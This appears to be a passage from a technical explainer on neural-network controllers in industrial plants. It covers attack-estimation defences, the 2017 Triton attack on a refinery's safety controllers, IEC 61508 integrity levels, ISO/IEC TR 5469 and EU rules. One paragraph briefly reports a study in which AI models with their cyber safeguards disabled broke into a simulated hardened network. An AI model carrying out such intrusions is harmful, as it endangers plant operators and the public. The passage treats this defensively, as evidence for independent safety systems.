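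The simulation is a fairly easy test. Near the target, both sine terms vanish and the attack becomes a constant push of 4. The accumulated sum in a PID controller is designed to remove constant pushes, so a much simpler controller might have done as well, but the comparison used only a controller without such a term. The safety test also used a network that had already learned the attack, whereas a real attacker would not let the defender train on it first.

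### When the estimate is wrong

In the one-state plant with K = 0.7, this defence gives

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + u_a(k) − û_a(k)

If the network's estimate of the false command has a constant error, the state settles at twice that error. A false command of 1 would push an undefended plant to 2, and an estimate of 0.8 reduces this to 0.4. But if there is no attack and the network estimates 0.5, the controller pushes the plant to −1. If the network has learned an attack of 1 and the attacker switches to −1, the plant heads for −4 until the network learns the new value, whereas without the defence it would head for −2.

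The network needs time to learn, and its first estimates in the drone simulation were far off. Lezhong Xu and colleagues say the design is unsuitable for plants with strict real-time requirements. These include many of the plants where an attack would do the most damage, such as the magnets of a tokamak.

The safety filter also depends on the estimate. Its margin of 0.4 is enough only if a wrong estimate changes the predicted h by no more than 0.4. If the prediction is too high by 1, the filter can approve a command that takes h to −0.6, outside the safe set. The filter's guarantee therefore depends on finding the right margin, which Lezhong Xu and colleagues left to future work.

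False readings would mislead the estimator in another way. If an attacker adds a constant b to the measurements, the network treats the unexpected readings as the effect of false commands. It adjusts its estimate until the reading is zero, which leaves the plant at −b. The network then reports a small attack on the commands, even though they are genuine, and the readings don't reveal the real problem.

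Sargolzaei's design estimates the combined effect of false readings and false commands, using a network of two robots as its example. *Neural Network-Adaptive Secure Control for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers the same kind of attack, on the readings of every state variable and on the commands, but its neural networks also have to learn the plant's equations. It tests the method on a simulated robot with two joints. Both works prove that the errors stay within a limit, which is much weaker than recovering the true state. In the 2025 proof, the limit grows with the size of the weights the network would need to represent the attack, so the error can be large when the attack is large. No estimator that uses only readings and commands can be right in both of the first two cases in the table.

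A fixed limit on the correction would restrict the harm from a wrong estimate, but it would leave large attacks partly uncorrected. The plant would still need protection that works when the estimate and the readings are both wrong.

### The Triton attack on a safety system

Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, had a separate protection system like the heated tank's, but much larger. Its safety controllers were supposed to stop the process when conditions became dangerous, whatever the ordinary control system was doing. In 2017, intruders attacked those controllers with malware now known as Triton.

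The intruders first gained access to the ordinary control system. According to Tripwire, they could have shut the plant down from there, but they went on to the safety controllers. The security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017), found that they had remotely reached the engineering workstation for the safety controllers and used Triton to reprogram the controllers. Dark Reading reports that the attack infected six controllers.

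The US Department of Justice, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, says the attackers wanted to disable the safety systems so they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Fortune (2022) reports that prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry.

The attack failed because it caused a fault that put some of the safety controllers into their fail-safe state, which shut the process down. knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃*, which reproduces a 2019 article from E&E News, reports that two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex on the evening of 4 August 2017, while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The US Treasury, quoted by CyberScoop, cites at least two emergency shutdowns.

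The fail-safe design helped, but the plant was also lucky. If the new code had run without a fault, the process could have continued without working protection, and the operators might not have known until they needed it.

Triton did not involve a learned controller, but it matters here because the best argument for letting a neural network run a plant is that a separate system will stop the plant if the network goes wrong. That argument is strong for random faults. If the main controller overheats a tank once in ten years and the protection system fails one time in a thousand, both fail together about once in 10,000 years. This assumes that the failures are independent, but an attacker who can reach both systems can disable the protection first and then overheat the tank.

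Separate hardware is therefore not enough. The ordinary plant network should also have no route to the safety controller or to the computer that programs it. A one-way link can still send the safety controller's readings to the operators. To change the controller's program, a technician can go to the cabinet and turn a key that permits changes. This slows maintenance, and owners who want remote support from a supplier will be tempted to add a connection. The same rule applies to the Simplex design, in which a trusted part of the chip controls the motors. If someone can update that part through the untrusted software, an intruder may be able to do so too.

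Keeping intruders off the plant network is also worthwhile, and CISA (2022) urges energy companies to separate it from their office network. But CERT-EU (2019) describes a second facility where the group behind Triton had allegedly been inside the networks for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group was still targeting the energy sector.

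In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Owners should therefore not assume that a private, hardened plant network will keep intruders out. The heated tank's second valve should close at 75 °C even if an intruder controls every computer on the plant network.

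## What safety standards and regulators ask of a learned controller

The second valve, which shuts off the heated tank's steam at 75 °C, performs a safety function. The main international standard for safety functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. These standards are voluntary in principle, but regulators, insurers and customers often expect owners to follow them. The reasoning behind the standards explains why engineers usually keep learned controllers out of safety functions.

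### From a hazard to a failure rate

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start with a hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong, how often and with what harm. Suppose the tank's contents give off a toxic gas above 90 °C. The ordinary controller would let this happen once in ten years, but the owner can tolerate it only once in 5,000 years. The valve may therefore fail to stop at most 1 in 500 such events, and this limit determines the safety integrity level (SIL) it needs.

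| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours that show the upper limit | Successful tests in a row that show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 3,000 |
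| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 30,000 |

The limit is on the chance that a function fails when needed if the plant needs it at most once a year, and on dangerous failures per hour if the plant needs it more often or all the time. The tank's valve needs SIL 2. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, does not allow a claim that any single system has a failure rate below the SIL 4 band. IEC considers this limit the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

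The controller's reliability matters even though it is outside the safety function. If a learned controller overheated the tank once a year instead of once in ten years, the valve could fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If the controller might overheat the tank every day, the limit on failures per hour applies instead. One event in 5,000 years is one in 44 million hours, which also requires SIL 3, and this target doesn't depend on how often the controller goes wrong. In this example, an owner who doesn't trust the neural network at all needs a SIL 3 valve instead of a SIL 2 one, as long as the valve can act fast enough to counter any command.

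If a safety function uses a network, IEC 61508 requires its designers to allow for messages that are corrupted, lost, repeated, out of order, late or forged. Designers usually give each message a sequence number and a check code, and have the plant enter its safe state if no valid message arrives within a set time. This suits the tank, because closing the steam valve is always safe.

### What failure-free hours can prove

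Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour. The probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). A failure-free test supports a limit on λ with 95% confidence if a controller at that limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Showing by test that a controller meets this limit takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. If the controller fails once during the test, the total rises to 47 million hours.

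The learned controller's 35-day (840-hour) run at Yokkaichi supports only a claim of no more than about one dangerous failure per 280 hours. Four years without a dangerous failure would support a claim of no more than one per 16 months. An engineer with only the four-year record would have to assume that the controller could overheat the tank almost once a year, and would choose a SIL 3 valve even if the controller actually failed much less often.

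Testing a thousand identical controllers at once would shorten the wait to 3.4 years. But a controller trained for one distillation column differs from one trained for another, so their hours can't simply be added together. Retraining also restarts the count of hours. BCOOLER, the cooling controller that retrained every day, never ran one version for much longer than 24 hours, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 8 hours. That limit is probably too pessimistic, because each version resembled the one before, but someone would have to show that the differences were harmless.

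Simulation is faster still. A thousand computers, each running a simulator at 1,000 times real speed, would finish 30 million hours in 30 hours. The result would be an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, which wouldn't account for any fault the simulator doesn't contain.

Functions that a plant rarely needs are much easier to test, because their chance of failure is measured per demand. If a team drove a forklift at a dummy 3,000 times and it stopped every time, that would show a failure chance below 1 in 1,000. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, though, because stops in a dry, bright hall are poor evidence of how the forklift would perform in a wet loading bay at night.

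### Why ordinary software can qualify

Engineers don't test ordinary safety controllers for 3,400 years either. They estimate how often the hardware will fail by adding up the known failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and the IEC accepts that nobody can generally estimate the probability of those. The standard instead lets developers claim that a function meets its target if they have followed all the requirements for specifying, building, reviewing and testing it.

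Neural networks fit this approach badly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that their developers work less from a specification and more from data. No requirement gives the purpose of a particular weight, so a reviewer has nothing to check it against. Developers therefore lack the usual evidence about how they built the software, and gathering direct evidence by testing would take far too long.

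The comparison makes ordinary software look somewhat better proven than it is. According to the IEC, the requirements for avoiding design mistakes rest on experience and judgement, so following them does not prove that a program fails less than once in 10 million hours. But engineers have decades of experience with safety software built to these requirements, and very little with neural networks in the same role.

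### Sorting AI by use and by type

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives advice rather than requirements, is the first international report on AI in safety functions to offer a general classification. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report suggests classifying each use of AI by how closely it affects the safety function. The examples here are for the heated tank.

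| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to close the second steam valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks the safety thermometer for drift |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the shutdown logic |
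| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the second valve has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer that forecasts the steam bill |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and check using existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs extra methods where those standards fall short, and Class III covers AI for which no known methods are enough. Parts of one system can fall into different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, for example, while the trained network is in Class II or III. A network with 750 parameters and a mathematical proof could reasonably be placed in Class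 II. A robot policy with billions of parameters probably belongs in Class III.

The report gives no acceptable way to use Class III technology at any usage level from A1 to C. Keeping a large neural network out of the safety function is therefore not always enough. If the controller often overheats the tank, the second valve has to act more often, which puts the controller at level C. Any class is acceptable at level D, as long as the AI is properly separated and its behaviour controlled. An owner could choose a valve that is reliable enough however often the controller fails, and argue that this puts the controller at level D. The report doesn't settle whether that argument works, and an assessor might reject it.

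The levels also determine when a system may learn. At levels A1 to C, training must finish before the system goes into service, and only level D allows it to continue afterwards. The report warns that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

The report recommends familiar designs for controlling an AI system, including a conventional backup controller and a supervisor that keeps commands within safe limits. It describes fixed command limits, like those at Yokkaichi, as inadequate for most plants that respond slowly, and suggests barrier functions instead.

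Another option is to run several neural networks and combine their outputs by voting. If two networks each miss one emergency in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss one in a million. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The report therefore recommends using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware. BCOOLER's ten networks shared a design and training data, and early versions all ignored the same settings.

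### Standards that are still in draft

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the report, has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as setting requirements for using AI within a safety function, protecting an AI system with conventional safety functions, and developing safety functions with AI. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 contains examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

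The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 applies to Class I software as usual, but to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft has no similar provision for Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a safety integrity level. If the new edition is published before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer developers of Class II software to unfinished requirements.

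IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the date voting on Part 1 closes, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The 2010 edition therefore still applies in December 2026. The third edition will specify how independent the people who check a safety function must be.

The IEC draft requires engineers to consider deliberate attacks in the hazard analysis but leaves the protective measures to separate security standards. The Triton attack is a good reason to treat those standards as mandatory.

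### Advice from nine security agencies

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 has no legal force of its own. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial plants, which matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. They advise owners to test a new system for delay before using it, first on test equipment and later with real control hardware.

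Owners should also decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. They should work out how to bypass or replace a failed AI system and add those steps to their existing safety procedures. For the tank, the rule might be to return control to the PID loop if the temperature stays more than 5 °C from its target for ten minutes.

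The agencies' advice to limit active control without a human in the loop is hard to apply to plants that need a new command every 20 milliseconds. The agencies partly address this by suggesting that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state should trigger human intervention. On a slow plant, an operator might have to approve any AI command that moves the valve beyond 80%, but a plant that can become unstable in milliseconds needs automatic protection.

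The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They cite the models' unreliability, including their tendency to produce plausible but false information. The guidance refers to "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear how far it applies to other neural networks. A robot policy built on a language model raises the same concern, but it could choose how a robot arm folds a shirt while a separate system decides when the arm must stop.

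### The European Union's rules

EU law deals with learned controllers in two places, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but an independent body has to assess these components. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. A learned controller that performs no safety function is outside this category.

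The regulation also requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazardous situation. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers of software-based safety systems must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

The AI Act, a separate law, places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That list would not normally cover an AI system that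 only saves steam in a chemical plant.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The duties for listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* includes critical infrastructure among these uses. The duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028.

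Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, which is much easier than proving compliance without one. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

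KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future be in the Machinery Regulation alone. The European Commission has to add them through a delegated act, which it can adopt without redrafting the whole regulation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. From January 2027 until then, a neural network that triggers a machine's emergency brake will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, but not the AI Act's detailed duties on matters such as training data.

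### Delay and distance around industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the robot itself and Part 2 to the finished installation, including tools, fences and sensors. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 one, has more explicit requirements for safety functions and adds requirements for security. It also includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which were previously in a separate document.

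One of these rules shows directly what delay costs. If a robot may keep moving while people are nearby, a sensor has to trigger a stop before anyone gets too close. The minimum distance is

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + margins

Here v_h is the person's speed, normally 1.6 m/s, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time from detection to the start of braking, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. The margins allow for sensor errors and for how far a person can reach before the sensor detects them.

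Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. Without margins, the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 m. If the stop signal goes over a network that adds 0.1 seconds, the distance rises to 1.15 m. If the network adds 0.5 seconds instead, the distance is 2.19 m, which is more space than many factories have around a robot.

As with the safety filter, only the delay of the system that stops the robot counts, not the delay of the neural network that plans its movements. But if the network also has to detect the person, its computing time is included in T_r, and its missed detections count as failures of the safety function.

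### Do the rules keep out safer controllers?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. The law firm Linklaters welcomed both the delay and the changes for AI-powered machinery. Parts of the machinery industry had pushed for those changes to avoid complying with two overlapping laws.

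Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue the opposite on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe an imaginary forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, and nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In their view, the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, and the change leaves workers waiting until 2028 for protections whose content nobody yet knows. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard can't create a duty that isn't in the law.

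The claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is overstated, because the regulation already requires independent assessment of self-evolving safety components. Its recording requirement should also help investigators in the forklift example. But the concern about a gap is reasonable, because the regulation has nothing as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data.

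They also warn against narrowing the definition of a "safety component", because this could take systems such as AI-supported brakes out of the high-risk category. The European Parliament says the amended definition covers only AI systems that are likely to have a negative impact. An AI brake that fails to stop for a person should meet that test, but manufacturers have an interest in arguing that their systems don't.

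There is little reason to think that safety rules block better controllers in ordinary process plants. At Yokkaichi, a learned controller has run for more than four years and saved steam, with conventional alarms and interlocks still in service to protect people if it fails.

The claim is stronger for machines that have to recognise people. A laser scanner can detect an object in a forklift's path but may not be able to tell a person from a box, and a forklift that stopped for every box would be useless. Suppose a neural network misses one person in 50. That is only good enough for SIL 1, yet added to an attentive driver, the network could prevent 98% of the collisions the driver would otherwise cause. If the network's misses were unrelated to the driver's, the driver would have to become 50 times as careless to cancel out the benefit, but the misses may well be related, since poor light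 affects both.

The logic of IEC 61508 doesn't rule out such a brake. The owner can install it as an extra and claim no safety credit for it, which means designing the rest of the protection as if the brake weren't there. ISO/IEC TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure isn't critical. The main restriction applies when the owner wants to drive faster or remove a barrier because the brake works so well, since people then depend on the neural network and one miss in 50 is too many.

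The rules are hardest to follow for plants without a simple safe state. A drone can't switch off its motors in midair, and a tokamak needs active control to end a discharge gently. If only a large neural network can do that job, the existing standards offer almost no way to approve it. An exception would be easiest to defend for a limited trial that puts nobody in danger, such as flying a drone over an empty field, and that requires the developers to record and report every failure.
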